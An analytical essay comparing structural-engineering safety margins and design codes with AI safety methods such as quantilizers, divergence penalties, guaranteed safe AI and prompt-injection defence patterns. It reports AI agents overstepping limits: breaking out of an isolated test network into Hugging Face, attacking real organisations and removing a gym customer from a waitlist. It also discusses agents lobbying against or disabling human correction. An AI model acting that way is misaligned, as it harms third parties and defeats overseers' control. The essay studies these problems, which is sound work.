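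Researchers have begun to pair large language models that propose structural designs with programs that check them. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach on 44 cases of five kinds, including beams, trusses and frames. The language model chose the dimensions, then a conventional program calculated the forces and compared sag, stress and slenderness with code limits. If the design failed, the model received a list of the violations, with the size of each and the direction in which to change the design. It had up to ten rounds to fix the design.

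With this feedback, 98.6 per cent of designs complied, compared with 56.8 per cent without it, and the designs made with it used about 5.8 per cent less material. Swapping one language model for another made no detectable difference, so Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the checker. They tested its calculations on ten standard problems, requiring results within 1 per cent of exact solutions or 2 to 3 per cent of an independent program's results. This is good evidence that the checker solves its equations correctly, but it can't show that the limits on sag, stress and slenderness cover every way the structures could fail. The high compliance rate was also partly to be expected, because the feedback came from the same type of check that determined compliance.

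The test in *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is more revealing because it held some checks back. The benchmark has 3,577 buildings under six families of codes, from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. In the paper's system, a language model can add a core or a wall, change the lateral system or pick different sections. A physics program searches column widths from 0.30 to 2.50 metres, in 50-millimetre steps, for the narrowest that passes. Only this program can accept a design. If no design passes, the system can report failure.

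After the search, each design was tested in two simulations that the search had not used, one with recorded earthquakes and one with wind that varied over time. Each beam's clear span also had to be at least four times its depth. The table gives the results for 390 answers with each language model, covering 130 buildings.

| Language model | Passed the checks used in the search (per cent) | Passed the new earthquake check | Passed the new wind check | Passed everything |
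|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 | 23.6 |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 28.2 |

With DeepSeek's model, at least a third of the designs that passed the search's checks failed the new earthquake check, as one would expect if the search had used up the margin. The search takes the narrowest column that passes, which leaves each design close to the limit of those checks, so many designs will fail a slightly stricter one.

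The figures don't prove that selection caused the failures, though. The simulations may be stricter than the checks in the loop, in which case designs by human engineers would also fail them more often. Testing this would require running ordinary designs with the same calculated margin through the same simulations. The simulations were also elastic and shook the building in one direction. They measured limits such as sway, so failing a check does not mean the building would collapse.

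The rule of proportion is easier to interpret. Checking it takes one division, yet more than half of the designs from DeepSeek's model violated it, because the search in this comparison did not include it. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that limits the beam depth before each trial, so that every candidate satisfies the rule. When a requirement is this simple, confining the search takes less work than checking the result afterwards.

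When a language model decided which designs to accept and everything else stayed the same, 58.43 per cent of the designs it accepted broke the code. A judge that often mistakes bad designs for good ones is enough to explain this, because a search that stops at the first accepted design will often stop at one accepted by mistake. The figure does not show that one model set out to deceive the other.

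Neither experiment shows that such systems are ready to design real buildings. *LMBuild* (2026), another benchmark of structures generated by AI agents, warns that good scores are not enough evidence for safety-critical use.

### What a margin could mean for machine learning

A beam's margin is a ratio of two forces. A machine learning system has no obvious equivalent, but Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, propose one. They start from risk, the average cost of a model's errors. The conditions in which people will use the model are uncertain, and the symbol θ stands for whichever conditions turn out to be true. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that someone could have chosen by knowing them in advance. The designer then picks the model that minimizes either

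max over θ of R(h, θ)/R*(θ)

or

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. They can lead to different choices. Suppose a system that detects pedestrians has to work in clear weather and in fog:

| Model | Error rate in clear weather (per cent) | Error rate in fog (per cent) | Worst ratio | Worst difference (percentage points) |
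|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 0.30 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.12 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Model A is better by the difference but worse by the ratio, since its worst ratio is twice model B's. If fog is common, A will miss fewer people. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply a similar ratio to fairness, where the risk of harm to a protected group might be limited to 5/4 of the risk to everyone else.

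These safety reserves protect only against conditions that someone has listed. If nobody listed snow, the maximum doesn't account for it. The reserves also compare a model's risk with that of the best available model, so a small ratio doesn't mean the model is safe if even the best one is dangerous. Both risks are estimated from data, so a designer who tries thousands of models and keeps the one with the lowest estimated ratio faces the same selection problem as before.

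Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a related problem with classifiers, which may seem most confident about cases far from the boundary between their categories. In regions with no training examples, that distance means little because the model's assumptions determine where the boundary lies. They recommend sending such cases to a person. A large margin on a case unlike anything in the data is like a large calculated strength for a concrete slab four metres deep.

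Other proposals borrow the idea of a margin but don't specify its size. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, include the factor of safety among more than 100 strategies from older fields. They think probabilities are impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong, especially when an adversary adapts. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) also propose a margin of safety in their catalogue of risk management measures for general-purpose AI.

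In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) uses bridge building with a safety factor of 3 to illustrate the step from a mathematical model to a real system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities. Holtman discusses the factor alongside "safety culture", which Gutfraind and Bier describe as an organization's habit of looking for risks and questioning doubtful practices. The factor is useful only if the people applying it also test materials, investigate failures and revise the number. Bridge designers can triple a load in tonnes, but before anyone can apply a safety factor to an AI agent, somebody has to find a quantity that tracks harm closely enough for tripling it to be useful.

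Holtman's own design removes the agent's incentive to obstruct people rather than relying on a larger margin. An agent that tries to maximize a score has a reason to obstruct people who may later want to change how it is scored. Penalizing manipulation would give the agent a reason to look for manipulation that the penalty misses. Holtman instead adds a balancing term that compensates the agent for exactly the future score it expects to lose when people make a change, so it gains nothing by obstructing them.

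He tried this in a simulated car factory. The agent scored 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people decided to penalize petrol cars. An ordinary agent gave up some production to lobby for delay, and when lobbying was effective enough, the change never came. With the balancing term, the agent did not lobby at any level of influence he tried. His proofs apply to every setting of the mathematical model, but they assume that the terminal through which people make changes keeps working. One of the remaining problems he lists is that an agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts.

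### Limiting the search

If searching hard for the best design uses up the safety margin, another option is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives a precise way to do this. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that competent people would propose. It ranks them by predicted value and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. With q at 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

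This limits the average harm. Discarding the lower 99 per cent makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as it was. In general, keeping the top fraction q makes each at most 1/q times as likely. If actions from the trusted distribution cause an average harm of c, and no action has negative harm, then the quantilizer's average harm is at most c/q. With c at 0.001 and q at 0.01, the limit is 0.1. It holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why the predictions are wrong. In the worst case, all the harmful actions are in the top 1 per cent, and the average harm equals the limit.

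The same reasoning gives a margin for structural designs. Suppose the formula's errors across the trusted designs have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. For any distribution of errors, the average error within any fraction q of the designs is at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. The table shows the safety factor this bound implies, alongside the largest typical overestimate if the errors follow a normal distribution.

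| Fraction q | Overestimate with normal errors | Limit for errors of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 1.31 | 2.70 |
| 0.001 | 1.40 | 24 |

A designer who picks at random from the top tenth could set aside a factor of 1.35 for the effect of selection, and a total factor of 1.67 would leave 1.24 for everything else. For the top hundredth, 1.67 is enough only if very large errors are rare. So a designer can set a margin for an optimised design, but has to limit the search and know how large the errors are among trusted designs. The limit applies only to the average over many choices, and a single choice can be worse.

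The guarantee weakens quickly if the system applies it one step at a time. A plan with ten steps, each from the top 1 per cent of what a trusted person might do next, can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The bound on the plan's harm is then meaningless unless its total harm is just the sum of the harms of its steps. Choosing among whole plans avoids this problem, but somebody has to supply a trusted distribution of whole plans.

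Developers of language models commonly use a softer restriction during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high score. They penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes each of its actions than the earlier version did. This average can stay small even when one action becomes enormously more likely.

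Suppose the earlier model would take some action once in 10³⁰ tries, and the new one takes it once in 1,000 but otherwise behaves the same. The new model's divergence from the earlier one is about 0.001 × ln(10²⁷), or 0.06, even though it makes this action 10²⁷ times as likely. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but its divergence is ln(100), or 4.6, which is about 75 times as large.

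*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while diverging very little from the model it started from and being no more useful. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than an exponential curve. For example, if a rare action earns a mistaken score of a million, taking it once in 1,000 tries adds about 1,000 to the average. When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real value, a weaker penalty on divergence does lead to more useful behaviour.

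They also measured the tails of some existing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that current training fails in this way, but future systems might use scores with heavy-tailed errors. A quantilizer avoids the worst of the problem because it can't make a one-in-10³⁰ action common. But heavy tails can still make it useless. If the formula is wildly wrong about 1 design in 100, the top 1 per cent may consist entirely of those designs.

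In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed replacing the KL divergence penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the squares of the changes in likelihood, so a single huge change raises it sharply. In the example with the rare action, the chi-squared divergence is about 10²⁴, while the KL divergence is 0.06. The average error can grow by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of the errors. The third column of the table gives this limit for a quantilizer. The protection again depends on how well someone knows the errors under the trusted behaviour.

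The trusted behaviour may be the weakest part. Nobody can write down the distribution of plans that a careful engineer would propose, so in practice a model learns to imitate the engineer from examples. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this undermines the restriction. A good imitator must give some probability to many different actions in a situation unlike its examples, including some that the person would never take. A capable agent can steer into such a situation and then behave badly while staying close to the imitator. They fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they consider present systems too weak to show it fully.

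Quantilizers have the same difficulty. If a careful person would take a catastrophic action once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000. If the model imitating that person would take it once in 1,000 tries because the situation is unfamiliar, the limit rises to 1 in 10. The limit is still mathematically correct, but it now depends on the imitator's chance of taking the action, which nobody has measured in unfamiliar situations.

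Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". An agent under this rule would avoid any action that a trusted person could plausibly refuse to take, and would ask for help when it was too uncertain to act. It would ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where a person's advice is also hardest to get and to check.

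## Could AI plans be confined to a validated set of forms?

To apply a building code, a checker only has to see whether a design stays within the listed forms and limits. The checker doesn't have to guess what a careful designer would have drawn, so the code doesn't require the trusted distribution that a quantilizer needs. AI developers could try to confine and check plans in the same way.

### What a code for plans would contain

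Such a code would need five parts, each with a counterpart in structural engineering.

| Part | In a building code | In a code for plans |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Drawings and section sizes that every engineer reads the same way | A notation in which each step has one meaning |
| Library | Approved connections and their size limits | Steps, each with the range in which somebody has tested it |
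| Rules for combining | Load combinations, and columns stronger than the beams they meet | What must be true before a step, and what is true after it |
| Checker | Building department or peer reviewers | A program or person able to reject a plan before it starts |
| Route for new entries | Tests, peer review and code changes | Trials of new steps, judged by someone who doesn't profit from them |

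A drawing of a steel beam is much less ambiguous than an instruction such as "tidy up the old records", which could mean sorting the records or deleting them. No checker can approve that instruction until someone decides which it means.

### Moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to move two million patient records from an old database to a new one. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's plan for a British research programme, lists health-record integration among the possible uses for mathematically checked AI work. The library for this job might contain six kinds of step. The limits below are invented.

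| Step | Tested limits | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old records | Read-only access, at night | Delete the copy |
| Convert them to the new format | Only types of data with an approved conversion | Convert the copy again |
| Load them into the new database | Batches of up to 50,000 | Empty the new database |
| Compare old and new | Every record | Nothing to undo |
| Switch a ward to the new database | One ward at a time, with the old database kept up to date | Switch back within 15 minutes |
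| Delete the old database | 90 days after the last switch, with a tested backup | Restore the backup, which may take days |

Each step has a precondition, which must be true before it starts. Call this Preᵢ for step number i, and let Postᵢ be everything known to be true once the step has finished within its limits. A plan passes if

Start ⇒ Pre₁, and Postᵢ ⇒ Preᵢ₊₁ for every later step

where ⇒ means "guarantees". The checker also confirms one condition that must hold throughout, which is that the hospital always has at least one complete, readable copy of every record.

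A plan that deletes the old database right after loading the new one fails the check, because loading doesn't guarantee that the two match. The list of conditions between the steps is a certificate, like the list of internal forces for a ductile frame, and the checker can confirm the conditions one at a time.

Being able to undo a step is useful for the same reason ductility is. If a nurse can't find a patient's chart in the new database, the ward switches back and loses only 15 minutes. The 90-day wait also adds a margin, which is a safety factor of 3 if the slowest mistake in earlier moves took 30 days to surface.

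The comparison has to cover every record, because a random sample could miss too many mistakes. If staff check 300 records at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong, which could still leave almost 20,000 wrong records.

Even a full comparison can miss a change in meaning. An empty allergy box may mean nobody asked the patient in the old database, but mean the patient has no allergies in the new one. Every record matches, so the checker approves the move, and a doctor could then prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The proof does not reveal this model error. Someone who knows both databases has to add the difference to the limits on the conversion step, and hospitals may learn of it only after an earlier move has gone wrong.

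### Founding a company

Suppose an AI is instructed to found a company and make it profitable. Some steps would fit in a library, such as registering the company's name or paying an invoice. But nobody can state what will be true after the step "find out what customers want". "Negotiate with a supplier" has no tested range, because the next supplier may want something that no earlier one did. The effect of "send an email" depends on what the email says, which could be an order for paper or a libel against a competitor.

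Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses this task to argue against detailed specifications in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He points out that when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. A library of tested business steps from that year could not have covered cloud computing, which later became a large part of the company.

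The owner could still limit what the AI founder can do, as companies do with employees. The founder might have a budget of £10,000 and need a signature for every contract. These limits cap its spending, but a false press release costs almost nothing to send and may do far more than £10,000 of damage. Many of its other steps are also hard to undo, such as making a public promise or a job offer.

The hospital's plan can be checked because someone can state the right result of each step in advance, though it may well have more steps than the founder's first month of work.

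### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars already confine them in this way. Each car has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is built to handle. One car's domain might be mapped city streets at up to 40 miles per hour, without snow. If conditions move outside the domain, the car should pull over or hand control to a person.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, it probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same domain. "Probably" is weak here, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing this test. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

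The total can also include too little testing in rare conditions. If one mile in a hundred was foggy, the test included 10,000 miles of fog, too few to rule out a failure every 3,300 foggy miles. The developer can either test much more in fog or remove fog from the domain. The American steel committee takes the second option when it leaves beams heavier than 408 pounds per foot off its approved list.

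*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar kind of claim for AI in general. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer may claim only that the system is safe within a tested range of conditions, and that outside that range it will stop, do less or call a person. Such a claim needs continuous monitoring, but Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the 112 studies they reviewed linked their claims to monitoring in use. A car's sensors can measure fog, but it is less clear what an agent that answers email should measure to detect a request unlike any in its tests.

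### Agents with a fixed list of actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Developers have begun to limit those actions mainly because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page and the model follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a harmful action.

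| Pattern | What the designer fixes | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a set list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
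| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the action chosen before that |

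In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two actions, reading today's calendar and writing to the boss's address, before it sees any calendar entry. A hostile entry cannot add a third action or change the address, but it can rewrite the whole message. Confining a plan to an approved form therefore does not ensure that its contents are good, just as rolling steel into an approved shape does not ensure that the steel is sound.

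These patterns supply several parts of a design code for plans. The action selector has a small library of actions, and code-then-execute uses a programming language, in which each step has an exact meaning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) also describes a checker that compares the plan with fixed security policies, such as which data may go where. Nothing runs until the plan passes, and the plan can't change afterward.

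The hospital could use map-reduce for the notes that doctors type in their own words. A separate model with no tools would read each note and answer only with codes from a fixed list of allergies. A strange or malicious note could then spoil only its own record out of the two million.

However, the patterns mainly protect against hostile text. If the model writes a bad plan before reading anything from outside, plan-then-execute only ensures that the agent carries it out. The security policies would catch the plan only if it broke one of them, so they would miss a plan that sends permitted data to a permitted address for a foolish reason.

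Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on current kinds of language model.

### Instructed and built-in boundaries

Lee and colleagues distinguish control-based claims, in which something outside the model enforces a limit, from intrinsic claims, which depend on the model's own behaviour. Running a model on a machine with no network connection supports a control-based claim, while training it to refuse certain requests supports an intrinsic one. An instruction such as "stay within the test network" also depends on the model's behaviour, because it works only if the model follows it.

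Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe four incidents in which agents acted outside the scope people had intended. They draw on reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, for the fourth incident, on Australian news coverage.

| Setting | Intended boundary | Built-in boundary | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security test | Solve the exercises as set | An isolated network, with a service for installing software | Used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
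| Anthropic security tests | Attack simulated targets, supposedly with no internet access | None, because a configuration error left the machines online | Broke into three real organizations |
| AISI security test | Attack a simulated target | None on outside contact, because AISI had allowed internet access | Sent malicious code to a real software project and invented people to support it |
| Gym booking | Find out whether the user could move up a waiting list | None, because the booking system didn't check who was cancelling | Removed another customer from the list |

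The OpenAI case shows that a clear boundary is not always enough. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "outside intended scope", noted that other agents were doing it, and concluded that it should continue. A better-worded instruction would probably not have stopped the agent.

In the Anthropic tests, an older model carried on after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Training can evidently improve this behaviour, but anyone who relies on it has to test each new model. That may be difficult. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on models that outside suppliers update without notice. Builders of steel frames had a similar problem in the 1980s, when mills began to sell much stronger steel under the same grade.

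Built-in boundaries can fail too. OpenAI's isolated network had a flaw that many agents were in a position to find. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, the chance of at least one finding it would be 70 per cent. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unofficial message board, so one agent's discovery could quickly reach the others. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

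Engineers can inspect and repair a built-in boundary without understanding the model. For example, they can close the faulty service or make the booking system check who owns a place. They can't inspect an instruction this way, because it works only if the model follows it.

These incidents don't show how often agents cross boundaries, since Lu and Bengio give no count of the runs in which agents stayed within them. Three of the four come from tests in which the task was to break into something. The gym case is more ordinary. The agent couldn't restore the other customer's place when the user asked it to, so a plan checker could have prevented the incident with a simple rule against steps that affect other people and can't be undone.

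### Dividing the work between bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a different kind of confinement, which limits the purpose of each AI system. He describes very capable AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and objects to picturing it as a single mind pursuing its own goals.

His later essay *The Open Agency Model* explains how such services could make plans. Some models would propose many different plans, others would criticize and compare them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget. *Role Architectures* adds that each model should do short tasks with designated inputs and actions, and that people should make the choices. Construction divides work in a similar way among designers, checkers and contractors.

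Several critics are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n². If n is 1,000, that is once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that the safeguards share, such as the same gap in their training data, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often. Communication can also undermine independence. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work independently, but they found a way to leave each other notes.

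Another objection is that proposing a good plan for a hard problem may take broad intelligence. A collection of services that are all too narrow can't found the company. But if one service is capable enough, its developers first have to make it safe, so dividing up the work has not spared them that problem. A defender can answer that this service only proposes plans and cannot act on them. That helps, but if the service keeps proposing plans until one passes, it will tend to produce one whose flaws the critics miss, even if that isn't its goal.

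### Proof relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose going beyond critics with guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

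The arrangement closely resembles a structural code. The world model corresponds to the load standard, the specification to the limit states, and the certificate to the designer's calculations. Where the world model is uncertain, it should if possible overestimate the danger, as load factors overestimate loads.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that a deeper theoretical understanding cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Theory deserves only part of the credit, because over the same period builders got more consistent steel, laboratories tested beams and connections, and committees set the loads that designers had to assume. The engineers who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had an advanced theory of suspension bridges, but it left out the effect that destroyed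 the bridge.

Ammann explains how certificates might work for systems too complicated for an ordinary proof. A simple example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. An engineer who finds such a function for a power grid's controller has shown that the grid will return to a steady state after a disturbance. Finding one may be very hard, but confirming that it always falls is much easier, so an AI system could search for the function and a small, trusted program could check it.

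Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing this work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to use AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

The programme has since become narrower. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have developed specialized AI because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. Ammann,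 who has taken over as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA says it changed course because AI was progressing quickly and because developers had made risky models openly available, which removed much of the point of demonstrating a safer way to release them. The change was not a response to a failure of verification, but it will leave less evidence about whether guarantees can cover physical and human systems. Existing projects in that area are to continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

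Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because code determines a program's behaviour much more closely than a treatment plan determines a patient's recovery. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood sustained attack by testers.

As proofs improve, Ammann expects the remaining risk to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. In the hospital example, even a perfect proof that every record arrived unchanged would not detect or fix the empty allergy boxes.

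### Is there anything to check against?

Byrnes thinks the most important AI systems will have no usable specification. Engineers who build very reliable products start by knowing what the product should do in every situation they care about. A bridge designer, for example, knows that the bridge must not fall or sway more than a set amount in a given wind. An AI that founds companies would be valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody could write down in advance what it should do.

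One reader replied that engineers should aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate for one kind of request to a language model. Byrnes compared this to designing a car for a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. He accepted that the car might be very reliable there, but said it could fail every time on a cold, wet road. He gave the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its rules, which developers have not eliminated after years of work.

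The two disagree less about narrow tasks than about how much those tasks matter. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, a plan with 10,000 independent steps has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. That rate is still good enough for the hospital, because it can detect most failures and repeat the step. The founder can't do this with a broken promise. Byrnes also expects an enormous economic incentive to build AI that runs companies by itself, and a well-confined hospital system doesn't reduce that incentive. He is right, but the same is true of any technical safeguard that people are free to leave out, whereas builders follow the load standard because governments have made it law.

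Another reply is that a founder needs only a list of things it must not do, not a detailed job description. One of Byrnes's readers suggested specifying the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes answers that an AI following only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and that if it follows the spirit, a long list is pointless because "don't do bad things" would work equally well. The second point goes too far, because even a well-meaning new employee needs to be told that the hospital takes an empty allergy box to mean "nobody asked". But such a list helps only an AI that is already trying to comply.

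For actions that no library contains, Lu and Bengio suggest forecasting the consequences of each important one with a separate model, trained only to predict and not to pursue goals. Other software would then allow the action, request a new plan, or refer the decision to a person. This could cover steps that nobody has tested, including many of the founder's. But it replaces a tested range with a prediction, and predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. A founder that searches thousands of actions for a good forecast will also select for actions whose forecasts are wrongly favorable.

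### Loopholes and combinations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues that if people forbid the plan a powerful optimiser ranks highest, the optimiser will turn to the nearest plan they forgot to forbid, which may be almost as harmful. For example, an agent that may not remove other customers from a gym's waiting list could email them to say the class is cancelled.

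This is a stronger argument against a list of prohibitions than against a list of permitted steps. Suppose the gym lets the agent only book a place, cancel a place or join a waiting list, each for its own user. The agent then can't affect another customer's booking or send an email. Approved steel connections work on the same principle, because the committee approves particular joints instead of trying to list every bad one.

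The optimiser can still search combinations of permitted steps. The gym agent could book its user into every class of the week and cancel all but one at the last minute. Each booking would follow the rules, but other people would lose places that nobody used.

The hospital could have the same problem. One step might mark records as inactive after they have moved, and another might delete inactive records to save space. Both steps could have passed every test, but running them in that order would delete the old database before anyone had compared it with the new one. The rule that a complete copy must always exist would stop this plan only if "complete" means that someone has compared the copy with the original.

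A library of 200 steps has 39,800 ordered pairs of different steps and almost 8 million ordered triples, so nobody can test every combination. Structural engineers also combine a small number of parts in countless ways, but they can check most combinations because the parts affect each other mainly through forces and movements, and the forces have to balance at every joint. The steps of a plan can pass data, money, passwords and promises to each other. A checker needs a separate rule for each of these and will miss anything the rules don't cover. For example, a limit of £1,000 per payment does little to limit total spending if the agent may make 100 payments and nobody adds them up.

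### When the load responds to the design

People can also change their behaviour in response to a plan and exploit its weaknesses, which snow on a roof can't do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A million accident-free miles in the first year would then be weak evidence of safety in the third. Criminals who learn that the hospital sends every unreadable record to a single clerk could flood that clerk with them.

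The nearest structural example is again Tacoma Narrows, where the deck's twisting changed the force of the wind. The example also bears on a dispute about what standard AI should meet. Some alignment researchers argue that advanced AI should require at least as much evidence of safety as engineers would require for a bridge of a completely new design. Others doubt that mathematical theory can provide such evidence. They argue that in a complicated real environment, people either fail to prove anything or prove it from assumptions that don't hold. Before engineers knew about resonance, in which well-timed small pushes build up into a large movement, any proof that a bridge was safe would have omitted it.

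Defenders of proof answer that a proof can cover effects nobody has thought of. If an engineer proves that a bridge is stable under every force up to a certain size and within a certain range of frequencies, the proof covers resonance even if the engineer never considered it. That is correct as long as the limits are realistic. At Tacoma Narrows they might not have been, because a force limit set in advance could have been too low once the deck began to twist.

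In practice, engineers test a new kind of bridge, watch it and limit its use rather than prove that it is safe, as they did with the printed steel bridge in Amsterdam. New kinds of AI plan could enter a library in a similar way. The hospital could try a new conversion step on a copy of its data, then on one ward. Staff would watch for errors, and the approval would expire when the software changes.

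This route works only if people can stop after a bad result. The city could remove the bridge, but Byrnes argues that AI systems able to entrench their own power would have to behave well the first time. He doesn't think gradual testing solves this. Someone worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere would learn little by first testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth.

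Small tests are more useful when a danger grows gradually. The old American formula for shear in concrete became steadily less reliable as slabs got deeper, so engineers could anticipate the problem by testing slabs of increasing depth. But at Tacoma Narrows, a test on a calm day would not have shown how violently the deck could twist.

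## What would the confinement cost an AI in capability?

An AI that may use only tested steps has to do without every plan that needs an untested one. The capability cost of the restriction is the value of the best plan available without it, minus the value of the best plan available within it, on the same tasks:

cost = max V(plan) over all plans − max V(plan) over permitted plans

V is whatever the owner wants from the task, such as correct records or profit. The restriction can't raise the highest achievable V, because every permitted plan is also available without it. For the hospital that moves two million records to a new database, the loss in V is probably close to zero. An unrestricted AI might finish a week sooner, but no plan can make the records more than completely correct.

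AI founders could lose most of their potential profit if they were confined to a library of tested business steps. Suppose an investor backs 100 of them. For 99, the best plan is an ordinary one that would earn £1 million. The other founder's best plan relies on an untried idea and would earn £900 million. Confinement would rule out 1 per cent of the best plans but about 90 per cent of the profit. The loss depends on how much of the value comes from untried ideas, and the number of tasks a confined AI can still do is a poor measure of that.

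Nobody knows the best plan for most tasks, so experimenters measure what a particular system achieves with and without the restriction. The difference depends on both the restriction and how well the system works within it. The system can do better with the restriction if it chooses badly without it.

### Writing the program first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines two of the agent design patterns already described, code-then-execute and the dual model. One language model writes a Python program from the user's request and a description of the tools, and another reads emails and web pages when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy. Hostile text can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add a new branch.

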